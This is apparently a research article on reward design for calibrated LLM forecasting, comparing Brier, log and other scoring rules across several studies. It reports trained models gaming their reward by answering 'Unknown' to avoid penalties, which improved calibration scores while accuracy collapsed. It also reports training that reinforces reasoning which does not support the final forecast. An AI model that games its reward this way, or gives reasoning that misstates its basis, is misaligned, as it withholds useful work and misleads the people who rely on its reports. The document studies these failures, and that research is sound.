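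The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B under three rewards. The last column is a new calculation from the published results. It shows the average reward that the model trained with a Brier weight of 1, which had no incentive to give up, would have earned for its answers at a weight of 2. Giving up on every question would have earned about zero.

| Dataset | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 | Brier weight 2 | Average reward for trying at weight 2 |
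|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 0.36 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA, missing paragraphs | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 0.01 |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.02% | −0.04 |

Doubling the Brier weight destroyed the model's accuracy on DeepMath but left it almost unchanged on BigMath. The last column fits this pattern well. Trying to answer was clearly worthwhile on BigMath and HotpotQA, while giving up on every question was better on DeepMath. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, trying was about as good as giving up overall, so the best plan was to give up on some questions.

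The model did roughly that. At a weight of 2, its accuracy was 53% when both needed paragraphs were present, compared with 63% under the correctness-only reward. Accuracy was 23% instead of 42% with one paragraph missing, and 10% instead of 21% with both missing.

The results on BigMath's hardest third fit less well. By the same calculation, trying those problems would have lost 0.16 on average, but the model answered 32% of them correctly, as it did under the correctness-only reward. Perhaps it could not distinguish them well enough from the easier problems, where giving up would have sacrificed a lot of reward. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will learn that giving up earns more reward.

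The danger depends on how often a model succeeds, so the same reward can be safe for a stronger model. Qwen 3 4B got 69% of DeepMath problems right at a weight of 2 and 70% at a weight of 1, although malformed answers make its results on that dataset less reliable. It did worse on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and often gave up. When both needed paragraphs were missing, it declined to answer 53% of the time at a weight of 2, 25% at a weight of 1 and 6% under the correctness-only reward, according to GPT-OSS-20B, another language model that judged whether each response attempted an answer.

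This behavior looks like progress on calibration measures, so a developer has to track accuracy as well to notice that anything is wrong. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, raising the weight from 1 to 2 improved Qwen 2.5's Brier score from 0.204 to 0.119 and its ECE from 0.064 to 0.041. On DeepMath, the collapsed model had an ECE of 0.005.

Giving up is sometimes acceptable. A weight of 2 works like an abstention threshold of 50%, and some users prefer "Unknown" to an answer that is probably wrong. But an answer honestly labeled as 30% likely to be correct contains more information than a blank, and the user can ignore it. A model that gives up during training also stops learning from the questions where it most needs to improve.

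### Why the log score is riskier

If the log score replaces the Brier score, again at a weight of 1, an honest attempt earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. Reducing the weight lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the log score's penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

Limiting the range of confidence solves the problem in practice. Tan and colleagues converted the models' whole numbers to probabilities between about 0.5% and 99.5%. With a log weight of 0.19, a correct answer then never scores below a wrong one with the same confidence. Qwen 2.5 3B kept its accuracy on all four datasets at that weight, but at a weight of 1 its accuracy fell to zero on DeepMath and to 9.5% on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

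The larger Qwen2.5-7B did not collapse when Damani and colleagues trained it with the log score on a similar version of HotpotQA. It got 59.5% of the test questions right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But it did collapse in a guessing game they designed to be uncertain, in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time. When trained with the log score, it gave an invalid answer and 0% confidence on nearly every question. A reward that worked on one set of questions therefore may not be safe on a harder one.

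### Rewards that lean toward one kind of error

Several rewards make both honesty and effort the best policy but penalize misreports differently. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. Tan and colleagues devised one family of rewards that penalizes overconfidence less and another that penalizes underconfidence less, each with a parameter that sets how large the difference is. They placed these on a scale from the correctness-only reward, at the overconfident end, to a "Brier-log hybrid", which gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

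The two cost columns below are calculated from their formulas for a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right. The other columns show the trained models' average confidence minus their accuracy, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Reward | Cost of saying 50% | Cost of saying 90% | Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | Qwen 3 4B, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | Gemma 4 E2B, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs |
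|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 38 | 59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 18 | 33 | 39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | −4 | 16 | 2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 1 | 18 | 2 |

The models broadly follow the predicted order in the top half of the table but not in the bottom half. The hybrid reward penalizes overstating a 70% chance by 20 points almost three times as much as understating it by the same amount. Yet Qwen 3 was slightly more overconfident with the hybrid reward than with the Brier score.

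Incentive strength may explain more of the pattern than the lean does. The Overconfidence-1000 reward penalizes errors in both directions only about a tenth to a seventh as much as the Brier score. The models trained with it may have stayed overconfident because calibration hardly affected their reward. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving every reward the same average penalty for misreporting and varying only the lean.

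There is also a theoretical reason to expect a weak effect. The expected reward is linear in the model's chance of being right, so a model that thinks this chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80% does best by reporting 70% under any of the strictly proper rewards in the table. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a model unsure of its chance has an incentive to lean toward the error with the smaller penalty. The lean can still matter if the reports vary randomly around their target, or if training stops before they reach it.

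### OpenForecaster and open-ended forecasts

OpenForecaster 8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to make forecasts, using about 52,000 questions, nearly all generated from news articles. One question in the project's dataset asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model reads up to five excerpts from earlier news, names a person and gives a probability that the name is right. A smaller language model then checks the name against the real outcome.

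The developers first used the RLCR reward, a version of the Brier score with a Brier weight of 1. Under this reward, a report of 0% always earns zero, while a report of 100% earns one point if the name is right and loses one if it is wrong. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but the trained model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on 40% of samples. Training on accuracy alone produced more correct answers but worsened the Brier score.

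In theory, an honest model never does better by giving up when the weight is 1. The developers' explanation is that this weight gives the model little reason to try. An honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so a name with a 5% chance earns 0.0025, a twentieth of what it would earn from a reward for accuracy alone.

Overconfidence could make this problem worse. A model that states a confidence of $q$ when its real chance is $p$ gets an average reward of $2pq-q^2$, which is negative whenever $q$ is more than twice $p$. If the name has a 5% chance and the model says 20%, it loses 0.02 on average and would have done better to answer "Unknown". Models often start out far too confident, so they may learn to give up before they learn to lower their confidence. This might also be why Qwen 2.5 3B reached an accuracy of only 26% on DeepMath with the Brier-log hybrid,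 which penalizes overconfidence especially heavily. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 16% of the time on DeepMath but stated an average confidence of 93%.

OpenForecaster solved the problem by adding another point for a correct answer. Dividing the combined reward by two gives correctness minus half the Brier score, so $k$ is 0.5. The overconfident attempt in the example now earns 0.03 instead of losing 0.02. The combined reward produced better accuracy and calibration than either reward alone. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the final model was competitive with models of more than 100 billion parameters, though all of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

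RLCR used a weight of 1 on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, probably because the questions there were easier. A weight of 1 is therefore only an upper bound, and a developer training on very hard questions may need a smaller one.

### Why yes-or-no forecasts are different

OpenForecaster's training also included about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored with the Brier score alone. This is safe because the model's answer does not affect the outcome. A larger weight only increases the penalty for misreporting, so an honest report is still best. If an event has a 30% chance and $k$ is 2, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 0% has an average penalty of 0.60. On an open-ended question, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right faces the same Brier penalty of 0.42, but it can avoid the penalty by choosing an answer that is sure to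 be wrong and reporting 0%.

A developer can therefore raise the Brier weight freely when asking whether a particular candidate will become prime minister, but not when asking who will. Asking for a probability for every candidate on a fixed list also stops the model from scoring well by naming someone with no chance and giving them 0%, because the score then includes the probability it gave the winner. The developer has to supply the list, because a model that wrote its own might fill it with people who have no chance and put 100% on "someone else".

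## Different scoring rules used to train the same forecaster

On yes-or-no questions, a developer can replace the Brier score with another proper rule without changing which report has the best expected score. But proper rules differ in how much they penalize the same error at different probabilities, so a rule may give a model a strong incentive to distinguish 50% from 55% and almost none to distinguish 5% from 10%.

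### Where on the scale an error costs most

The Brier score is equivalent to a series of small bets on tickets at every price, all with the same weight. Other proper rules are built from the same bets but weight the prices differently, a general result that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) restates. If $w(q)$ is the weight on price $q$, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $r$ expects to lose

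$$L(p,r) = \int_p^r (q-p)\,w(q)\,dq.$$

Each ticket that the forecaster wrongly buys or passes up costs the difference between its price and $p$. If the error is small, the weight hardly changes between $p$ and $r$, so

$$L(p,r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(p)\,(r-p)^2.$$

*On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) shows that the weight $w(p)$ is also the curvature, or second derivative, of the expected loss at the honest report. A small error in the report therefore raises the expected loss by about half of $w(p)$ times the squared error.

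For the Brier score, $w$ is 2 everywhere, so a two-point error adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty whether the forecaster's belief is 5% or 50%. For the log score, $w$ is $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5%, so the same error adds 0.0008 at 50% and about 0.0042, or five times as much, at 5%. The approximation for the log score is rough near 0% and 100%. At a belief of 5%, the exact increase is 0.0034 for reporting 7% and 0.0057 for reporting 3%.

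The weights also imply a guess about who will use the forecast. Of the two farmers who heard the frost forecast, one should cover his crops when the chance of frost reaches 10% and the other when it reaches 50%, so an error matters to them only if it moves the forecast across one of those thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds training rewards by averaging over the thresholds that users might have. An even spread of thresholds gives correctness minus the Brier score, which is the same reward as RLCR. Another spread gives a reward resembling the log score.

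### One model trained under five rules

In 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. They trained gpt-oss-120b separately under each of five strictly proper rules, using 7,076 resolved questions for training and 965 for testing. Every run had 200 training steps and the same learning rate, with no KL penalty or group normalization.

The five scoring rules were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by $\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$, where $r$ is the reported probability. The beta family lets a designer choose which probabilities get the most weight. Beta(2,8) puts most of it on low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it around 50%. The next table, calculated from the formulas, shows the penalty for a small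 error at each probability relative to the penalty for the same error at 50%.

| Rule | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 10.7 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

Under Beta(8,8), the expected penalty for reporting 10% when the true chance is 5% is about 1/3,000 of the penalty for reporting 55% when the true chance is 50%. A model trained with this rule is much like a forecaster whose pay hardly depends on their forecasts of unlikely events.

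All five rules improved the model. The results below cover five forecasts for each test question. The last column gives the average response length in tokens.

| Training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE | AUROC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
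| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score, log score and calibration of the five rules. This is plausibly because only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so many good forecasts lie well below 50%, where Beta(8,8) penalizes errors only lightly. The two rules that penalize errors at low probabilities most heavily, log and Beta(2,8), produced the best calibration.

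The researchers also scored every model under every rule. The model trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five trained models under its own rule, and the spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third under theirs, behind the models trained on the Brier and log scores. Since the same report is best under all five rules, a model trained on one rule can do well under another. Training on Beta(8,8) seems to have worked poorly because questions far from 50% contributed so little to the training signal.

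The rules unavoidably differ in scale as well as shape, which complicates the comparison. At 50%, the log score penalizes a small error twice as much as the Brier score does. An optimizer such as Adam cancels a constant factor, but not one that changes from question to question. The researchers did not tune the learning rate for each rule, and a better setting might have helped Beta(8,8). The experiment also used a single model, much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and a single set of news questions. Beta(2,8) might do badly on questions that mostly resolve yes.

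### Repeating the log and Brier runs

In the main comparison, each rule had only one training run. The log-trained model's Brier score was 0.0005 worse than the Brier-trained model's, while both models improved on the untrained model by about 0.021. Random variation in training could easily produce such a small difference, so Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds each.

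| Training | Brier score, three runs | Average Brier score | Average log score | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.066 |

The order reversed, with log training now slightly ahead on the Brier score. Neither result means much, because runs under the same rule differed by more than the two averages did. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, though one of their three runs had an ECE of 0.063, similar to the Brier-trained models. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both rules.

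None of the other three rules had repeat runs, so the ranking of the spherical and Beta(2,8) models is uncertain. The Beta(8,8) model's poor calibration is less likely to be due to chance, since its ECE of 0.095 was well above that of any log or Brier run.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues separated these reasons into bias, information and noise, using a statistical method that one of them, Ville Satopää, had published with other colleagues in 2021. Bias is a tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Information is variation in the reports that matches what happens, such as higher forecasts for events that then occur. Noise is variation unrelated to what happens, such as when a model given the same evidence answers 20% on one attempt and 40% on the next.

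The method assumes that each forecast comes from a hidden, normally distributed signal, and it estimates how much each component contributed to the change in the Brier score. The next table gives these contributions as a percentage of the untrained model's score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Training | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
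| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Under every rule, more than half of the estimated improvement came from less bias. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the original did, which suits a question set that mostly resolves no. A developer might get much of that benefit by correcting the original model's forecasts afterward instead of retraining it. Xu and colleagues describe a separate calibrator that outperformed training a model specifically for forecasting, and they recommend comparing the two approaches with the same data and computing power. Without that comparison, developers may credit training for fixing a bias that a simpler tool could also fix.

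Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different test. They collected the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after forecasting training, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The trained model's articles improved these models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and original versions of GLM-4.5-Air were given identical articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of that 0.06 advantage may have come from better default probabilities.

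The choice between the Brier and log scores seems to affect information and noise more than overall accuracy. Across the three repeated runs, forecasts from the Brier-trained models contained more information, while those from the log-trained models had less bias and noise. Low noise matters more to someone who acts on a single forecast than to someone who combines several, because averaging reduces random noise. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts from each model in the main comparison, the Brier score fell by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and by 0.0026 for the log-trained one.

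Response length may explain part of the difference in information. The models trained on the Brier score and Beta(8,8) had the largest information gains and also wrote the longest responses. These rules may have encouraged more thorough reasoning, or the runs may have drifted toward longer answers by chance and the extra reasoning helped. Comparing the rules at a fixed response length would help separate the two explanations.

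### Why larger rewards do not remove the noise

Single outcomes are so noisy that it takes about 340 questions to show that an honest 70% beats a report of 60% under the Brier score. The formula for the weights gives the number for other rules and other errors. Compare a policy of reporting the true chance $p$ with one of reporting $p+d$, where $d$ is small. Under any smooth proper rule, the honest policy leads by an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}w(p)d^2$ per question, while the lead on a single question varies with a standard deviation of about $w(p)\,d\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the average lead to be two standard errors above zero, the number of independent outcomes must be about

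$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The weight $w(p)$ has canceled out. Making the reward ten times larger multiplies both the honest policy's lead and the noise by ten, so the developer needs just as many outcomes as before. Switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help either. Under both rules, it takes about 10,000 outcomes to detect a two-point error at 50% and roughly 1,900 to detect one at 5%. A rule can only direct more of the training toward some probabilities than others, and the noise at those probabilities grows along with the incentive.

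Sampling more answers to each question doesn't solve the problem, because all of them are scored against the same outcome. If the unlikely result occurs, they will all push the model the wrong way, however many there are. Training on more events helps, and so does a lower learning rate, which lets errors from different events cancel before the model has changed much.

This also suggests why training mostly reduced bias. If a model's forecasts are too high on every question, all 7,076 training outcomes are evidence of the error, which is enough to detect one of about two points. An error limited to one kind of event that makes up 140 of the questions would have to be about 15 points to be detected as clearly.

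Reusing an event at several dates can also help by showing the model what the evidence looks like at different stages. When Ye and colleagues trained on forecasts from several dates before each of 1,028 events resolved, the model's Brier score on later events was 0.626, compared with 0.668 when they used one date per event, even though the additional forecasts added no new outcomes. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

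### Training on coin flips

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much noisy outcomes impair training when the true probability is known. Levy took school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. Levy rewarded one copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B based on how far its response was from the correct answer. For a second copy, a weighted coin flip turned the correct answer into 0 or 100, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format.

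After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right. The format-only model got about 67.5%, and the models trained on coin flips averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concluded that the random outcomes were usually harmful. But the coin-flip average is only one standard deviation below the format-only result, and by the formula above, 512 outcomes are too few to reveal a consistent error smaller than about nine points. The test also counted only exact answers as correct.

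Levy's training also used group normalization, which Bereket and Leskovec later linked to overconfidence. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that this weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. The normalization might explain why the coin flips seemed to do harm instead of just failing to help. It is a less good explanation for Levy's runs on real forecasting questions, where models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% every time, probably in part because of noise or weak evidence.

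Training on single outcomes is inefficient because they are noisy, but it has worked elsewhere, including for gpt-oss-120b and for the 14B model that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide to the company's training software, uses only 1,024 questions, with 32 forecasts per question in each of two passes, and reports that most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

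### Win rates in American football

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7B model to state, at any point in a National Football League game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Grading each forecast by the game's final result made the model's calibration worse. They then graded each forecast against a less noisy target, the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations, and this worked.

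For the Brier score, this replacement is equivalent to averaging many noisy rewards in advance. If teams won a share $h$ of past games from a certain situation, the average Brier score of a report $r$ over those games is

$$(r-h)^2 + h(1-h).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so grading against $h$ favors the same reports as grading against each past game separately. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A single result differs from that by 30 or 70 points, while the win rate over 100 independent games typically differs by about five.

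That calculation holds only if the games are independent, and football data contain less independent evidence than they seem to. All the plays in a game share one final result, so 150 plays from the same game are closer to one outcome than to 150. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) simulated a simplified version of football with known win probabilities to show how hard it is to recover them from such noisy, highly correlated data. Using win rates from similar situations reduces the noise but, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not eliminate it. Broader groups of situations include more games, but the situations are less alike.

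With win rates as the reward and no written reasoning, the 7B model became as well calibrated as the betting market. It was better calibrated than a frontier model with no forecasting training, but the two had the same Brier score, so the frontier model must have been better at separating likely winners from likely losers. A simple table of past results also matched that Brier score. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can teach a language model good probabilities, but not that the model improves on the table. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information about the game.

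### Damage to written reasoning

When the football model reasoned in words before answering, training on single outcomes made its reasoning incoherent. Reinforcement learning normally strengthens the whole response, including the reasoning before the number. Suppose several attempts reach different probabilities and the underdog wins on a lucky last-minute play. Training then favors the attempt that gave the underdog the highest chance, however bad its argument was. Xu and colleagues also warn that training tends to reinforce reasoning that explains the result instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand.

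Singh and colleagues prevented the damage with a gradient mask, which blocks updates to the written reasoning and trains only the final forecast. The reasoning stayed coherent and the forecast followed from it. But with the mask, training can no longer directly reward better arguments. If the reasoning misses an important fact, the model can only learn to make a better forecast from that incomplete reasoning.

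Without such protection, a model could give a well-calibrated forecast after an argument that doesn't support it. Anyone who reads the argument to find out what the model believes would then be misled, even if the probability is accurate.

### Market prices as a substitute for outcomes

Past win rates are available for football because teams face similar situations thousands of times, but no such rates exist for whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 1, 2026, which is one of the questions in Turtel and colleagues' dataset. For events like this, a prediction market's price can provide a target between 0 and 1.

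Levy trained small Qwen models on prices from 512 of Polymarket's busiest markets, with a reward based on the log score. The 1.5B model's average score against the market prices rose from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger but now old model. Levy graded both models against market prices rather than actual outcomes, so the scores show that the small model learned to predict prices, but not that it became better than Claude at predicting events.

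Xu and colleagues describe the choice as one between variance and bias. Outcomes are noisy but correct on average, while prices are steadier but include the market's mistakes. A model trained on Manifold's early prices, for instance, could learn their bias toward yes, and more data wouldn't correct it. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes the opposite switch, from Polymarket prices to real outcomes. The author used prices at first because they made training more stable, and switched after building a better environment for the model to search in.

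## Leaderboards, prize tournaments and live trading accounts

Developers use scores to choose among finished forecasters as well as to train them. They look for the one that ranks highest on a leaderboard, wins a tournament or makes the most money in a trading account. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster has the best expected score but not the best chance of coming first.

### When only first place pays

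Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie and a random draw decides. If one reports 70% and the other reports anything higher, even 100%, the higher forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The table also covers the case of nine rivals, all reporting 70%.

| Report, with a belief of 70% | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning against one rival | Chance of winning against nine rivals |
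|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 70% | 70% |

If nine rivals all report the forecaster's honest number, even an underestimate gives it a better chance of winning than honesty does, because a forecaster who matches everyone else can win only through the tie-breaking draw. A bigger prize makes the problem worse, since it raises the gain from exaggerating without giving the forecaster any more reason to care about its score. If there is a single rival and it reasons the same way, both will keep raising their reports until they reach 100%. Neither can then gain by reporting less, because any lower report would win only 30% of the time.

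Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated larger contests. One had five questions about quantities, 30 ordinary players, and one player who knew the correct probability distribution for every question. This player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast in the best way found, and 17.3% when distorting two. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried many distortions and kept the best. With about ten questions, most of the incentive to distort a single forecast disappeared.

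Exaggerating still helped in another of their simulations, which had ten yes-or-no questions and 35 players. Skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random were the most likely to finish in the top five. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly were the least likely to, behind even unskilled forecasters, whose large errors sometimes happened to be in the right direction.

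Sempere and Lawsen also found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was improper even without any ranking. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore

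$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 2/52} \approx 74\%.$$

A top forecaster on CSET-Foretell, which used the same kind of score, noticed this. The forecaster commented that a question would bring a lot of points if it resolved yes, but probably couldn't resolve no for five years, by which time the points would no longer matter.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that honesty need not be the best strategy even in a long contest, contrary to what many people assumed, although the distortion it identifies makes forecasts more moderate. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the probability of every event and the others know nothing, so they report 50%. Suppose the informed forecaster is 90% sure each time. Honest reports of 90% beat the rivals as long as fewer than 30% of the events go the unexpected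 way, while reports of 70% beat them as long as fewer than 40% do. Hedging worsens the informed forecaster's average score but makes it less variable, so bad luck is less likely to erase the lead.

A leader can gain very little from hedging. With 32 events, the honest leader in this example already wins 99.92% of the time, and hedging raises that to 99.999%, a gain that even a slight interest in accuracy would outweigh. Forecasters who are behind have an incentive to exaggerate instead, because exaggeration makes their scores more variable and gives them a better chance of a lucky win. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters will stay close to their beliefs if both have a real chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's reports. Under those conditions, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning.

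### Choosing AI forecasters by rank

A leaderboard can favor exaggerated forecasts even if no model is trying to win. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. A good forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. A model that treats one winner as certain will do very well on all of those questions if it is right and badly if it is wrong.

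The paper gives a simpler example with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether each flip in a later series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. A calibrated forecaster reports a 50% chance of heads for each flip and gets a log score of −0.69. A forecaster that always reports 67% averages −0.64 if the flips favor heads and −0.87 if they favor tails, for a worse overall average of −0.75. But if another entry always reports 33%, one of these two will almost certainly beat the calibrated forecaster in a long series, so a developer who keeps only the top entry will almost never keep the calibrated one. More flips don't help, because they all depend on the same hidden coin.

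Paleka and colleagues had no clear evidence that language models make correlated bets like this. They doubted models were consistent enough to carry one assumption through many answers. Their evidence of deliberate exaggeration came from people, including the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted choosing answers to maximize their chance of winning.

Newer results show that AI forecasters can gain and lose from correlated bets, but they don't show that forecasters exaggerate to rank first. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. An early version of Grok 4.20 had the best account on February 6, up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. On February 11 it lost 9% in a few hours when several related positions settled against it, and it finished the period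 down 20%.

Different agents can also be wrong about the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studied groups of ten agents, mostly copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all ten were right or all ten were wrong far more often than independent forecasters would have been. A leaderboard full of similar models therefore has fewer independent competitors than it appears to. To test for deliberate exaggeration, researchers could give one model the same questions twice, telling it once that its average score counts and once that only first place counts.

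### ForecastBench and the Metaculus bot tournament

ForecastBench, the largest public leaderboard, shows how hard it is to tell skill from luck among the top forecasters. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters ($p = 0.41$). The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

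Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 entries that had enough resolved questions with the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. However, the benchmark's scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. Some of the 442 may have done worse partly because their price was out of date.

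Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast both beat the market. Dominus estimates that chance alone would have produced about two such results, but takes these two more seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand. However, the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi for its rank on the same leaderboard, so the same luck could explain both that rank and Cassi's result against the market.

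On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models averaged about 51.5 without seeing the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored higher, at 70.9. Copying isn't necessarily dishonest, since the price may be the model's best estimate, but it makes a high rank weak evidence of independent forecasting skill.

Metaculus ran a tournament in spring 2026 with 173 bots, 297 scored questions and a prize pool of 50,000 dollars. It ranked bots by the sum of their peer scores, which measure how well each forecast did against those of the other entrants. This rewards bots for answering more questions. Two bots had average scores high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 questions. Honest reports maximize the expected prize if the payment rises in proportion to the score. If the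 payment rises faster than that, bots have a reason to take risks.

To compare bots with human professionals, Metaculus chose the ten best bots on one set of questions and tested them on 99 others. Using separate questions removes much of the luck from the selection, but both sets covered the same months, so one surprising event could have affected both. The bots' combined forecasts trailed those of ten professionals by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

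### Profit without accuracy

A forecaster's trading profit depends on how it bets as well as on its probabilities. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that believes an event is 90% likely when the market price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The market price is closer to the true chance, but the forecaster still makes an average of ten cents on each contract it buys.

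A forecaster can also beat the market's Brier score and lose money. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%, and the market prices them at 10, 89 and 1 cents. A forecast of 61%, 39% and 0% has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market. But the forecast makes the first outcome look the most underpriced, and a trader who buys it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5.

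Gu and colleagues prove that a suitable betting rule turns greater accuracy into expected profit if the market is liquid enough. For a yes-or-no event with true chance $p$, market price $m$ and report $r$, the Brier version buys $2(r-m)$ contracts, or sells them if this number is negative. If the trades don't move the price and there are no fees, the expected profit is

$$2(r-m)(p-m) = \left[(p-m)^2-(p-r)^2\right] + (r-m)^2.$$

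The part in brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster who is more accurate than the market makes money on average. The last term can also make a less accurate forecaster profitable. In the 90% example, the forecaster trails the market by 0.08, but the last term adds 0.16, leaving a profit of 0.08.

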